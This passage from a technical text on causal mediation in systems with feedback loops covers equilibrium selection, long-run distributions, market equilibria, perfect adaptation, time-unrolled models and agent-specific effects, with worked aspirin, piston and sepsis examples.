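In the binary model, the least-pain rule gives the drug a total effect of 1, and a most-pain rule gives it 0. Both figures are consistent, but the least-pain rule also implies that everyone recovers after stopping the drug, which is false if pain persists. No rule based only on the dose and the background factors can reproduce the three states in the table, because the first and last states differ but have the same dose. One could include the starting state among the background factors, but each treatment would then change the starting state for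 the next.

For mediation, the rule for selecting an equilibrium must also cover the equations that remain after someone fixes the mediator or a single signal. If these equations have no solution, there is no equilibrium to select.

### Reporting all the possible effects

A more cautious analyst can report every effect that the equilibria allow. For the drug in the binary model, the set of total effects is {0, 1}. In the S-shaped model, raising the dose from 0 to 0.5 allows four total effects, even if we ignore the unstable equilibria, which the slightest disturbance would upset:

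| Pain at dose 0 | Effect if pain settles at −1.10 | Effect if pain settles at 2.47 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.92 | 0.81 | 4.39 |
| 1.92 | −3.02 | 0.56 |

We cannot tell from the range −3.02 to 4.39 whether the drug makes pain worse. The range is this wide mostly because it includes pairs of equilibria that the change in dose cannot connect. If we follow the dynamics, the effect is 0.81 starting from the lower equilibrium and 0.56 starting from the upper one. An analyst who knows the dynamics but not where each patient starts can therefore conclude that the average effect lies between 0.56 and 0.81.

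Some models of games also leave the choice open. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), a player who is indifferent between several actions may take any of them. The paper cautions that its loops have a specific form because they represent game-theoretic equilibria, and they may not suit arbitrary dynamical systems.

### Averaging over the long run

The probabilities in a random process can settle even if the values never do. Poole and Crowley (2013), in *Cyclic Causal Models with Discrete Variables*, propose using this long-run distribution because ordinary structural equations can have no solution when variables are discrete. Let $A$ and $B$ be two yes-or-no variables that affect each other, with hidden factors that determine how each one responds. For some values of these factors, $A$ must equal $B$ while $B$ must be the opposite of $A$, so the equations have no solution. If the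 factors are independent and none is certain, this combination has a positive probability. The model is therefore inconsistent unless the factors are dependent.

Poole and Crowley instead update one variable at a time, drawing its new value at random with probabilities that depend on its direct causes. If none of these probabilities is 0 or 1, the process has exactly one long-run distribution, whatever its starting state. But the distribution can depend on the order of the updates.

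In their example, $B$ copies $A$ with probability 0.9, and $A$ takes the opposite value to $B$ with probability 0.9. A third variable, $C$, is true with probability 0.9 if $A$ and $B$ agree and 0.1 if they differ. When $A$ updates before $B$, the two agree 90% of the time by the time $C$ updates, so the probability of $C$ is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82.$$

When $B$ updates before $A$, they agree only 10% of the time, and the probability of $C$ is 0.18. Mixing the two orders can produce any value in between. Yet in both orders, $A$ and $B$ are each true half the time, and every variable responds to its direct causes with the same probabilities.

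They also bound the difference that the order can make in a model of this shape. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that $A$ is true when $B$ is true and when it is false, and let $p_3$ and $p_4$ be the corresponding probabilities for $B$ given $A$. The difference is at most

$$\frac{2\,\big|p_1(1-p_2)(1-p_3)p_4 - (1-p_1)p_2p_3(1-p_4)\big|}{1-(p_1-p_2)(p_3-p_4)}.$$

The two products in the numerator are the probabilities of the two contradictory combinations in the structural equations. In the example the bound is 0.8 and the actual difference is 0.64.

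Randomness also removes the dependence on history, but sometimes only after a very long time. Suppose an untreated patient in the binary model moves from the low to the high equilibrium with probability 0.001 per day, and back with probability 0.003. In the long run, the patient is in pain 25% of the time. If the drug always causes pain, its total effect is 0.75. This figure depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it would be the same if both were a thousand times smaller. With the original probabilities, however, a patient who has just stopped the drug still has about a 92% chance of being in pain 30 days later.

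The long-run distribution gives total and controlled direct effects on probabilities, but not nested counterfactuals, because the process draws new random values at every step and no patient keeps the same background factors throughout. Poole and Crowley distinguish their calculations from counterfactual reasoning.

### Small changes around one equilibrium

For a small enough change, the existence of other equilibria often does not matter. Besserve and Schölkopf (2021), in *Learning soft interventions in complex equilibrium systems*, call a model locally uniquely solvable if, near a given equilibrium, it has exactly one solution for every nearby value of its parameters. For smooth equations $v = f(v, \theta)$, it is enough that the matrix $I - \partial f/\partial v$ has an inverse at the equilibrium. The local effect of a parameter $\theta$ then follows from the slopes, as in the earlier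 discussion of nonlinear models:

$$\frac{dv^*}{d\theta} = \Big(I - \frac{\partial f}{\partial v}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}.$$

One can therefore split a local effect by the first or last arrow of each path, and the two splits can disagree, as they do in linear models.

In the S-shaped model, the local effect of the dose on pain is $1/(1 - 2\,\text{sech}^2 Y)$, where $\text{sech}^2$ is the slope of tanh. At the lower equilibrium, it is 1.20 at dose 0 and about 3.5 at dose 0.5. The effect grows without limit as the dose approaches 0.53, where that equilibrium disappears. At the middle equilibrium for dose 0, the formula gives −1, but no patient would stay there long enough to show this effect.

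Besserve and Schölkopf use such derivatives to design policies for economies with feedback. In their toy model with three sectors, one sector learns to use energy more efficiently. This saves energy directly, but it also makes the sector's product cheaper, which increases demand. In their simulation, the total effect was to increase energy use. When they added a tax that adjusted to keep final demand for the product constant, energy use fell, so the direct effect was to save energy.

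### Direct and indirect effects in a market

Prices create a feedback loop between supply and demand, and economists have defined direct and indirect effects for such markets. Munro, Wager and Xu (2021), in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, consider $n$ people, each of whom receives a treatment at random with some probability. Let $W_i$ be 1 if person $i$ is treated and 0 otherwise, and let $W_{-i}$ be the treatments of everyone else. The average direct effect is the effect of people's own treatment on their own outcomes:

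$$\tau_{ADE} = \frac1n\sum_i E\big[Y_i(W_i = 1;\, W_{-i}) - Y_i(W_i = 0;\, W_{-i})\big].$$

The average indirect effect is the effect of one person's treatment on everyone else's outcomes, added up over those others:

$$\tau_{AIE} = \frac1n\sum_i\sum_{j \ne i} E\big[Y_j(W_i = 1;\, W_{-i}) - Y_j(W_i = 0;\, W_{-i})\big].$$

Here $E$ averages over the random assignment of treatments. The sum of the two effects is the rate at which the average outcome changes as everyone's probability of treatment rises. It approximates the difference between treating everyone and treating no one.

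Munro and colleagues assume that people affect one another only through prices, and that exactly one set of prices balances average supply and demand. Take a market with one good, and let $p^*$ be its equilibrium price. Let $y(w, p)$ be the average outcome of people with treatment $w$ at price $p$, and $z(w, p)$ their average excess demand, which is demand minus supply. In a large market,

$$\tau_{ADE} \to y(1, p^*) - y(0, p^*), \qquad \tau_{AIE} \to -\frac{y_p}{z_p}\big[z(1, p^*) - z(0, p^*)\big],$$

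where $y_p$ and $z_p$ are the slopes of average outcome and average excess demand with respect to price.

For example, suppose a training programme helps farmers grow more. Income is $y = p + 3w$ and excess demand is $z = 10 - 2p - 2w$, where $p$ is the price and $w$ is training. The direct effect is 3. The indirect effect is −1, because the larger harvest lowers the price. Training everyone lowers the price from 5 to 4 and raises average income from 5 to 7, so the total effect is 2.

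The direct effect holds the mediator, price, fixed, as Pearl's does. But nobody has to control the price, because a single farmer is too small to move it. Trained and untrained farmers face the same price, so an ordinary randomised trial measures the direct effect. The trial does not measure how income and excess demand respond to price, which is needed to calculate the indirect effect. Munro and colleagues propose measuring these responses by adding small random changes to the prices that individuals face.

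### No effect at equilibrium, despite a working route

The bathtub illustrates a harder case for effects on equilibria. Enlarging its drain raises the outflow for a while, but the outflow eventually returns to the rate of the inflow. Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, call this perfect adaptation: a variable responds to a lasting change and then returns to its original value. One of their other examples is a viral infection. With every constant except the input set to 1, its equations are

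$$\frac{dC}{dt} = s - C - CV, \qquad \frac{dV}{dt} = (C - 1 - R)V, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = (V - 1)R.$$

$C$ is the number of cells that the virus can infect, $V$ is the number of infected cells and $R$ is the strength of the immune response. The body produces new cells at rate $s$. When there is an immune response, its strength can stay constant only if $V = 1$. Raising $s$ from 4 to 6 therefore does not change the equilibrium number of infected cells, although that number rises temporarily. The equilibrium strength of the immune response doubles from 1 to 2.

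Holding the immune response fixed shows an effect of $s$ that does not appear in the total effect. If the immune response stays at 1 while $s$ rises to 6, the number of infected cells settles at 2, so the natural direct effect is 1. If $s$ stays at 4 and the immune response is 2, the number settles at 1/3, so the natural indirect effect is about −0.67. These do not add up to the total effect, which is exactly zero, because $s$ and the immune response interact. The total effect remains zero for other values of the constants as long as the system settles with an immune response.

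Some mediators cannot be held fixed in such a system. Holding the number of infected cells at 1.5 makes the immune response grow without limit, because $R$, like the depth of the bathtub, cancels out of its own equilibrium equation, leaving $V = 1$. The construction by Mooij and colleagues therefore does not apply.

*Beyond Structural Causal Models* (2018) proposes causal constraints models, which pair each equation with the interventions under which it holds. The paper proves that these models can represent the equilibria under every node intervention, provided that the dynamics have a suitable unique solution under each one. But as Blom and Mooij point out, such models have no graph, so they lack the arrows needed to define a path-specific effect.

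Perfect adaptation can also mislead researchers who infer causes from equilibrium data. If production rates vary from patient to patient independently of everything else, they will not correlate with the number of infected cells. Blom and Mooij suggest that adaptation may explain why some algorithms infer the wrong causal direction between proteins.

### Settling before or after the intervention

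Dash (2003), in *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, asks whether one gets the same model by intervening and then letting the system settle as by letting it settle and then intervening. In symbols, the question is whether

$$\text{Equilibrate}(\text{Do}(\mathcal M, U = u), X) = \text{Do}(\text{Equilibrate}(\mathcal M, X), U = u)$$

for a dynamic model $\mathcal M$, any variables $U$ that one fixes and any variable $X$ that settles. Dash shows that the answer is sometimes no, a result that also appears in *Restructuring Dynamic Causal Systems in Equilibrium* (2005).

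The main example is a gas under a movable piston. In suitable units, the pressure $P$ equals the weight $F$ on the piston at equilibrium, and the gas law links pressure, height $H$ and temperature $T$:

$$P = F, \qquad PH = T.$$

With $F = 1$, heating the gas from $T = 1$ to $T = 2$ raises the piston from 1 to 2 and leaves the pressure at 1. Now suppose someone clamps the piston at a height of 1. Solving the equilibrium equations in order suggests that weight determines pressure, and that pressure and temperature then determine height. In this model, fixing the height replaces the gas law, so the pressure stays at 1 at any temperature. A real clamp removes the balance between pressure and weight and leaves the gas law in force, so heating the gas raises the pressure to 2. With height as the mediator, the controlled direct effect of temperature on pressure is therefore 1, but the equilibrium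 model gives 0.

Fixing the upward force on the piston causes a worse failure. If this force differs from the weight, the piston never comes to rest.

This seems to contradict the theorem that the order of the steps makes no difference. Blom and colleagues trace the disagreement to different meanings of "causal graph". Dash's graph comes from the order in which the equilibrium equations can be solved, whereas Mooij and colleagues label each equation by its origin. The balance of forces comes from the piston's motion, so it is labelled with the height. An analyst who keeps this label replaces the correct equation and gets the correct pressure.

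The problem is more serious for someone who must infer the graph from equilibrium data alone. In Dash's simulations, models learned from such data gave wrong predictions for some interventions. The bathtub had four correct graphs, depending on the time scale. *Learning Why Things Change* (2012) restates Dash's condition that fixing a variable is safe if the variable directly affects its own rate of change. If it does not, and settles through feedback from other variables, the prediction for some intervention will be wrong.

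Weinberger (2021), in *Intervening and Letting Go*, replies that these failures do not make the equilibrium model inadequate. One causal model describes what happens when someone fixes a variable, and another describes what happens when that variable is free to vary. Weinberger sees no basis for preferring either. This is a fair defence of using the piston model to predict what heating does to a free piston. It is less helpful for mediation, because a direct effect requires fixing the mediator, and the model for the free piston wrongly predicts what happens when the mediator is fixed.

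### Why an equilibrium does not reveal the route

Even a correctly chosen equilibrium shows only where the system ends up. Any given change in dose produces the same changes in aspirin and pain in the aspirin model as in the earlier drug model without feedback. A calculation based only on those changes therefore gives the same result for both drugs, even though their headache-free versions would have different effects.

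Selection rules can also fail to show which path produced an effect. In the binary model, the dose and all the equations are the same before treatment and after it stops, but pain has risen by 1. A selection rule can identify the new state, but it attributes the rise to a change of equilibrium rather than to any arrow. Yet the drug caused pain, the pain led to aspirin, and the aspirin sustained the pain after the drug was gone, so the influence travelled along $X \to Y \to M \to Y$. If the patient had taken no aspirin during treatment, the pain would have ended with the drug.

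## Replacing the loop with a model over time

The third repair replaces the loop with a model over time. If aspirin and pain act on each other from one day to the next, the modeller can write separate equations for each day's aspirin and each day's pain. No variable in this unrolled model influences itself, so Pearl's definitions apply unchanged, and every path-specific effect has one value on each day. But the modeller still has to decide which paths count as indirect, and some effects never approach a fixed value as the days go on.

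### A loop as shorthand for a process

Economists took this position long before there was a theory of causal graphs. Wold and Strotz (1960), in *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems*, traced the causal meaning of a coefficient in a set of simultaneous equations to an underlying causal chain, in which earlier values affect later ones. The simultaneous system either approximates this chain or describes its equilibrium. On this view, questions about causal paths should be answered using the chain.

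Basmann (1963), in *The Causal Interpretation of Non-Triangular Systems of Economic Relations*, disputed a stronger claim attributed to them, that only triangular systems are causal. A system is triangular if one can order its equations so that each variable depends only on earlier ones. Basmann constructed a simultaneous model that is not triangular and argued that it is still causal.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Causal Diagrams and Causal Models* (2012), posted on the forum LessWrong, argued more bluntly that if a cyclic graph only describes an equilibrium, one might as well use the time-indexed model, because the cyclic graph adds nothing to it.

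Replacing the loop with a model over time works as a matter of definition, since a complete model over time can express anything the loop can about a settled system. But such a model is hard to get. Researchers may have one measurement per patient, taken long after the patient settled, and many different processes lead to the same equilibrium. Sometimes the system has no natural order to recover. Poole and Crowley give the example of land-use decisions in which the action at each location depends on the actions at neighbouring locations. Experiments that fix one variable at a time can reveal every direct effect in such a system without showing which variable responds first.

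### When one can ignore a short lag

If the loop approximates a chain, the approximation should be good under some conditions. *Interdependence As a Specification Error* (Strotz, 1960) examined models that treat slightly delayed influences as simultaneous. As the delay shrinks to zero, the likelihood of the delayed model does not approach that of the simultaneous model, so estimates from the simultaneous model can mislead however short the delay is.

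Fisher (1967), in *A Correspondence Principle for Simultaneous Equation Models*, replied that economic data are seldom snapshots. They are usually averages or totals over a period, such as a quarter's consumption. Suppose that a period contains $n$ short lags, that outside influences $b$ stay constant within it, and that the variables $y_k$ after $k$ lags obey

$$y_k = Ay_{k-1} + b.$$

Averaging over the period gives

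$$\bar y = A\bar y + b + \tfrac1n A(y_0 - y_n).$$

Apart from the last term, these are the simultaneous equations. The last term vanishes as the lags get shorter only if $y_n$ grows more slowly than $n$. For this to hold from every starting point, each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $A$ must satisfy

$$|\lambda| \le 1, \qquad \lambda \ne 1.$$

In the aspirin model, the eigenvalues for aspirin and pain are $\pm\sqrt{bc}$, so the loop gain must be at least −1 and less than 1. The gain of 1.6, which gives a total effect of −5, is outside this range. A gain of exactly −1 is allowed, even though pain then cycles forever, because its average over many cycles is the equilibrium value of 0.75.

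The condition also rejects a gain of −1.5, even though a patient's aspirin and pain would settle if they adjusted gradually. Fisher knew this. Some pattern of unequal lags will usually make a rejected model pass, but relying on it means claiming that short lags are negligible only if they differ in particular ways. Fisher called this a possible position "but not a comfortable one."

Economists also use parts of a model separately, for example to predict what happens if a government takes control of one variable. Fisher therefore requires every submodel obtained by deleting equations and treating their variables as given to meet the same condition. The antacid model with gains of 1.2 and −0.9 passes as a whole but fails once the antacid is fixed. Fisher applied a nonlinear form of the test to a 23-equation model of the American economy. The full model passed, but 34 of about 140 submodels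 failed, and all 34 contained the equations for hours worked and for wages and salaries. A large model can have thousands of submodels, and *Generating Submodels of a Simultaneous Equation Model* (Steuert, 1974) gives an algorithm that lists them from the model's graph.

Applying the test requires knowing which variable each equation determines. This is obvious for most equations, but Fisher names supply and demand as an exception because economists know too little about how prices form out of equilibrium.

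Deleting an equation and taking its variable as given is a node intervention, so Fisher's tests do not cover edge interventions. The earlier model with three variables and six arrows passes all of Fisher's tests, but fixing the signal on the arrow from $x_3$ to $x_1$ gives the remaining system an eigenvalue of exactly 1, which Fisher's condition rules out. Anyone who wants path-specific effects therefore also has to test the models produced by the edge interventions.

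In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Fisher grants that simultaneous equations may only approximate a chain with very short lags, but does not conclude that economists should abandon them. If the data are averages over periods much longer than those lags, the equations that relate the averages still contain loops.

### The aspirin model day by day

Now let aspirin and pain respond to each other with a delay of one day, and leave out the background factors:

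$$M_t = aX + cY_{t-1}, \qquad Y_t = bM_{t-1} + dX.$$

The coefficients are the same as before. Aspirin and pain start at 0, and the patient takes one unit of the drug every day from day 1. Pain then rises towards 2.5, taking the same values as in the earlier step-by-step calculation.

The unrolled graph has a separate copy of each arrow for each day. For pain on day $T$, each of the three divisions described earlier corresponds to its own choice of arrows:

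- **Last arrow.** For the direct part, only $X \to Y_T$ carries the change in dose. For the indirect part, every arrow except $X \to Y_T$ carries it.
- **First arrow.** For the direct part, all the arrows $X \to M_t$ stay at baseline. For the indirect part, all the arrows $X \to Y_t$ do.
- **Simple paths.** All the arrows $Y_{t-1} \to M_t$ stay at baseline, and whatever the remaining routes do not explain is the contribution of feedback.

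| Day | Total | Last arrow: direct, indirect | First arrow: direct, indirect | Simple paths: direct, through aspirin, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1, 0.9 | 1.4, 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.4 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1, 1.1 | 1.4, 0.7 | 1, 0.5, 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.26 | 1, 1.26 | 1.56, 0.7 | 1, 0.5, 0.76 |
| Limit | 2.5 | 1, 1.5 | 1.67, 0.83 | 1, 0.5, 1 |

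The three divisions agree for the first two days because no influence can travel all the way around the loop in that time. From day 3 they differ, and each approaches the value it had in the equilibrium model. Unrolling the loop therefore lets us define all three in terms of arrows, but it gives no reason to prefer one.

Replacing the loop with a model over time removes one obstacle. No choice of arrows in the graph with the loop produced the natural indirect effect. The unrolled graph has a separate copy of $X \to Y$ for each day, so the copy that leads to day $T$ can stay at baseline while the earlier copies carry the change.

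The limits in the table depend only on the four coefficients. If pain responded to aspirin on the same day, it would rise through 1.5, 2.1 and 2.34 instead, but every limit would be the same. This partly answers the complaint that nobody observes the timing, because in a linear system an analyst who can defend the coefficients, and the claim that the system settles after each edit, can calculate the long-run divisions without knowing the delays. But Poole and Crowley's example showed that in random models with discrete variables, the order of updating can change the long-run result.

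### Effects that never settle

Some edits leave a system that does not settle. One example is the three-variable model with the signal from $x_3$ to $x_1$ held at its baseline of 0. If all three variables update once per step, raising $u_1$ by 1 raises $x_3$ by 8.75 after ten steps and by about 17.7 after twenty. The effect is well defined at each of these times.

The unrolled model gives more information than an equilibrium analysis because it shows how quickly the edited system moves away. But the result depends on time, so the analyst has to justify the choice of date. The date may be obvious for a drug that patients take for ten days, but no date is clearly right for a permanent change in policy.

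### More routes every day

In the aspirin model, each extra day also adds a route, so exactly $T$ routes lead from the dose to pain on day $T$, one of each length. Each route begins with a different arrow, so the effect along any set of routes is well defined, and there are $2^T$ sets. By day 30, there are more than a billion path-specific effects of aspirin on one patient's pain.

If aspirin use and pain also persist, so that each depends on its own value the day before, the number of routes grows to $2^T - 1$. When there are several mediators and they affect one another, the number of possible paths through any one of them grows faster than exponentially with the number of mediators, as Luo, Shi and colleagues (2023) note in *Multivariate Dynamic Mediation Analysis under a Reinforcement Learning Framework*.

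In practice, people choose a rule that treats every day alike, such as "hold the arrows from dose to aspirin at baseline throughout". This makes the list manageable again, but it also brings back the choice between first arrows, last arrows and simple paths.

### The length of the time step

Few processes outside digital electronics have a natural time step, so a modeller who unrolls a loop has to choose one, often the interval between measurements. This choice can change which arrows the model contains.

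Suppose a researcher records the aspirin model only every second day. Applying the daily equations twice gives

$$M_t = 0.4M_{t-2} + 1.8X, \qquad Y_t = 0.4Y_{t-2} + 1.5X.$$

The total effects are still 3 for aspirin and 2.5 for pain, but aspirin no longer appears in the equation for pain. The researcher would conclude that the drug's whole effect on pain is direct, although in the daily model, 1.5 of that 2.5 goes through aspirin when paths are sorted by their last arrow. The example is extreme because influence alternates strictly between the two variables, so it always returns after two days to the variable where it started.

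Psychologists meet the same problem when they ask people several times a day how they feel and fit a network of lagged effects to the answers. Ryan and Hamaker (2021), in *Time to Intervene*, illustrate it with a hypothetical system of stress, anxiety, self-consciousness and physical discomfort. If $\Phi(\Delta t)$ is the matrix of lagged coefficients for measurements an interval $\Delta t$ apart, then

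$$\Phi(1) = \Phi(\tfrac12)^2.$$

Stress and anxiety both have small positive effects on later discomfort in the hourly network, but strongly negative effects in the half-hourly network for the same system. Researchers use such networks to choose targets for therapy, and here the choice would depend on how often they sent the questionnaire. By two common measures of influence, physical discomfort is the best target in the hourly network and anxiety is the best in the half-hourly one.

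The signs can differ because an hourly coefficient is a total effect over the hour, including effects that pass through unrecorded values of the other variables. Reading the coefficient as a direct effect is therefore a mistake, even if the model has no hidden common causes and fits perfectly.

Ryan and Hamaker recommend differential equations, whose coefficients describe influence from moment to moment and do not depend on when measurements are taken. In the differential equations for the aspirin model, with both adjustment rates equal to 1, the lagged coefficient of aspirin on later pain is about 0.05 at an interval of 0.1, 0.20 at 1, and 0.06 at 5, while the coefficient in the differential equation stays at 0.5. The three divisions also keep their limits in continuous time.

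This approach requires an assumption about how the system moves between measurements, and the analyst must still choose a time horizon. *Examining the utility of process-focused data driven psychological networks*, a recent experiment with one chronic-pain patient, describes it as a large advantage of continuous-time networks that they do not need evenly spaced assessments. The study measured each variable's influence at a single interval, the median gap between assessments, and notes that faster relationships might matter more for treatment.

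### When the timing is unknown

Researchers often know which variables influence which but not how quickly. An epidemiologist may be sure that smoking damages the lungs but unable to date each intermediate step. A summary causal graph shows the influences without their timing. It has one node for each variable's whole history, and an arrow from $X$ to $Y$ if $X$ at any time affects $Y$ at the same time or later. The summary graph can contain loops even though the full graph over time has none.

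Ferreira and Assaad (2024), in *Average Controlled and Average Natural Micro Direct Effects in Summary Causal Graphs*, ask which direct effects one can estimate from observational data, knowing only this graph and the maximum delay. Their "micro" effects run from $X$ at one moment to $Y$ at another. The controlled version fixes all other direct causes of $Y_t$ at chosen values, while the natural version gives them the values they would have had under the old setting of $X$.

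They prove that the controlled effect is identifiable if $Y$ shares no loop with any other variable and no hidden common cause links $Y$ to any of its direct or indirect causes. $Y$ may still depend on its own past. Under these conditions, the researcher can compare cases that differ in $X$ but agree on every other possible direct cause of $Y_t$.

This strategy fails if the first condition fails. Even with no hidden common causes, a loop between $Y$ and another variable rules out identification by adjustment, the standard method of comparing similar cases within groups and averaging over the groups. Suppose the summary graph has a loop between aspirin and pain. The graph does not show whether today's aspirin is a cause or an effect of today's pain. The researcher has to adjust for today's aspirin if it is a cause, but adjusting for it introduces a bias if it is an effect.

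Identifying the natural effect requires further conditions. $X$ must not share a loop with another variable either, no variable may be a possible direct cause of both $X$ at the earlier moment and $Y$ at the later one, and no hidden common cause may link $X$ to a cause of $Y$. These conditions are sufficient, so some effects that don't meet them may still be identifiable.

Knowing the delays resolves the ambiguity. In the daily aspirin model, today's aspirin cannot affect today's pain, so a researcher can safely adjust for yesterday's aspirin. Unrolling the loop therefore helps with estimation only to the extent that researchers know the delays, and people who draw loops usually don't.

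### Earlier outcomes and later mediators

Many path-specific effects cannot be identified even when the graph is fully known. Suppose yesterday's pain adds to today's, and we want the drug's effect along paths that avoid aspirin. This effect includes the path $X \to Y_1 \to Y_2 \to Y_3$ but excludes $X \to Y_1 \to M_2 \to Y_3$, so pain on day 1 must take its new value in the equation for day 2's pain and its old value in the equation for day 2's aspirin.

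Statisticians call a variable in the position of $Y_1$ a recanting witness. The relevant average depends on how the same patient would respond to two different levels of day 1 pain, and researchers can't observe both responses in any trial. A recanting witness therefore generally makes the effect unidentifiable, as $Z$ does in Pearl's example of the route $X \to Z \to W \to Y$. With linear equations and known coefficients, however, we can still calculate the effect by multiplying the coefficients along each route.

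The basic aspirin model avoids the problem because each of its routes begins with its own arrow and no two split later. But most real outcomes persist, so the earlier outcome affects the later one, and in a feedback system it also affects the later mediator. Recanting witnesses are therefore the normal case.

One response is to ask for something less than a nested counterfactual. Luo and colleagues do this for a sequence of treatments $A_t$, mediators $M_t$ and outcomes $R_t$, in which each period's mediators and outcome depend on those of the period before. They borrow the structure from reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions have consequences that carry over into later rounds. Over $T$ periods, the total effect is

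$$TE = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial}{\partial a} E[R_t \mid do(A_s = a \text{ for all } s \le t)].$$

The direct effect has the same form, except that the intervention also fixes all the mediators. The formula then averages over the values the mediators would take in the treated population, rather than using each patient's own counterfactual mediator values. The indirect effect is the difference between these two effects.

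In the aspirin model over five days, these definitions give a total effect of 8.76, a direct effect of 5 and an indirect effect of 3.76. These effects are sums over days, so they grow without limit, but their daily averages approach 2.5, 1 and 1.5. The method's division therefore matches the division by last arrow.

Luo and colleagues also separate each mediator's contribution into an immediate effect and a delayed one, which carries over from earlier treatments and mediators. The effect on pain on day 5 can be split in a similar way. Sorting paths by their last arrow attributes 1.26 of the effect to aspirin. Of this, 0.5 comes from the previous day's dose by the shortest route, and 0.76 comes from older doses whose effects have gone round the loop.

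Their application is a 26-week randomised trial in which an app prompted first-year doctors in the United States to rest, walk or sleep. The outcome is mood, and the mediators are activity, sleep and heart-rate variability. The estimates rely on linear equations. For an unlimited horizon, the coefficients must also stay constant over time, because otherwise one would have to guess how the system behaves after the data end. Later work has divided long-run effects in other ways. For example, Dufour and Wang divide them by the position of every variable at an intermediate date.

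### Responses between agents

When the variables in a loop are people's decisions, we often want to know how much of an effect passes through a particular person. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) shows that path-specific effects can measure this poorly even in a fully unrolled model.

In their example, an AI system recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, and a clinician may override each recommendation. The patient does poorly after treatment C. Treatment E might have worked better, but perhaps only because the clinician would have reacted to it differently. To isolate the part of the effect that runs through the clinician, one could show the clinician recommendation E while the patient's condition responds to C, and keep the AI's later recommendations as they were.

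Suppose the clinician ignores the recommendations and decides from the patient's condition alone. This path-specific effect is then always zero, because the patient's condition is held fixed. But E might have changed that condition by the next round, which could have changed the clinician's next decision. Letting the condition respond to E creates the opposite error, because the effect can then be positive for a clinician who never overrides a recommendation.

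The agent-specific effect uses three worlds:

1. The AI recommends E, and everyone responds naturally.
2. The AI recommends C, and everyone responds naturally.
3. The AI recommends C, the clinician takes the actions from the first world, and the AI's later recommendations come from the second.

The effect is the difference in outcome between the third world and the second. It is zero for a clinician who never overrides, and captures reactions to changes in the patient's condition. A path-specific effect compares only two worlds, so it cannot always express this effect. Triantafyllou and colleagues define a broader kind of effect, with two separate sets of fixed arrows, that includes both this effect and path-specific effects.

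The aspirin model gives a simple example if the patient, who decides how much aspirin to take, is treated as the agent. The agent-specific effect of the drug is the change in pain if the patient stayed off the drug but took the aspirin they would have taken on it. This is the natural indirect effect through the whole sequence of aspirin doses. If pain persists from day to day, no choice of arrows in the unrolled graph gives this effect from day 4 onwards, because the aspirin dose on day 3 must depend on all the pain that the drug caused on day 2, while only the part of that pain that came through aspirin may carry over to day 3.

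Estimating agent-specific effects is at least as hard as estimating path-specific ones. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that the average effect is unidentifiable whenever the outcome comes more than one step after the action, again because of a recanting witness. To make it identifiable, they assume that each variable's possible values can be ranked so that a higher background factor never leads to a lower-ranked value. Any process of this kind has a model that satisfies the assumption and fits the same data, so no one can refute the assumption from data alone. In one of their simulations, assuming the wrong ranking made the estimates much less accurate.

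A sepsis simulation study examined alternative actions that would have raised the probability of success in failed treatments by at least 0.8. Even when the clinician trusted the AI fairly well, close to 40% of the AI's alternative actions had an effect above 0.75 through the clinician alone. An auditor using total effects would have blamed the AI's original recommendation in all of these cases.
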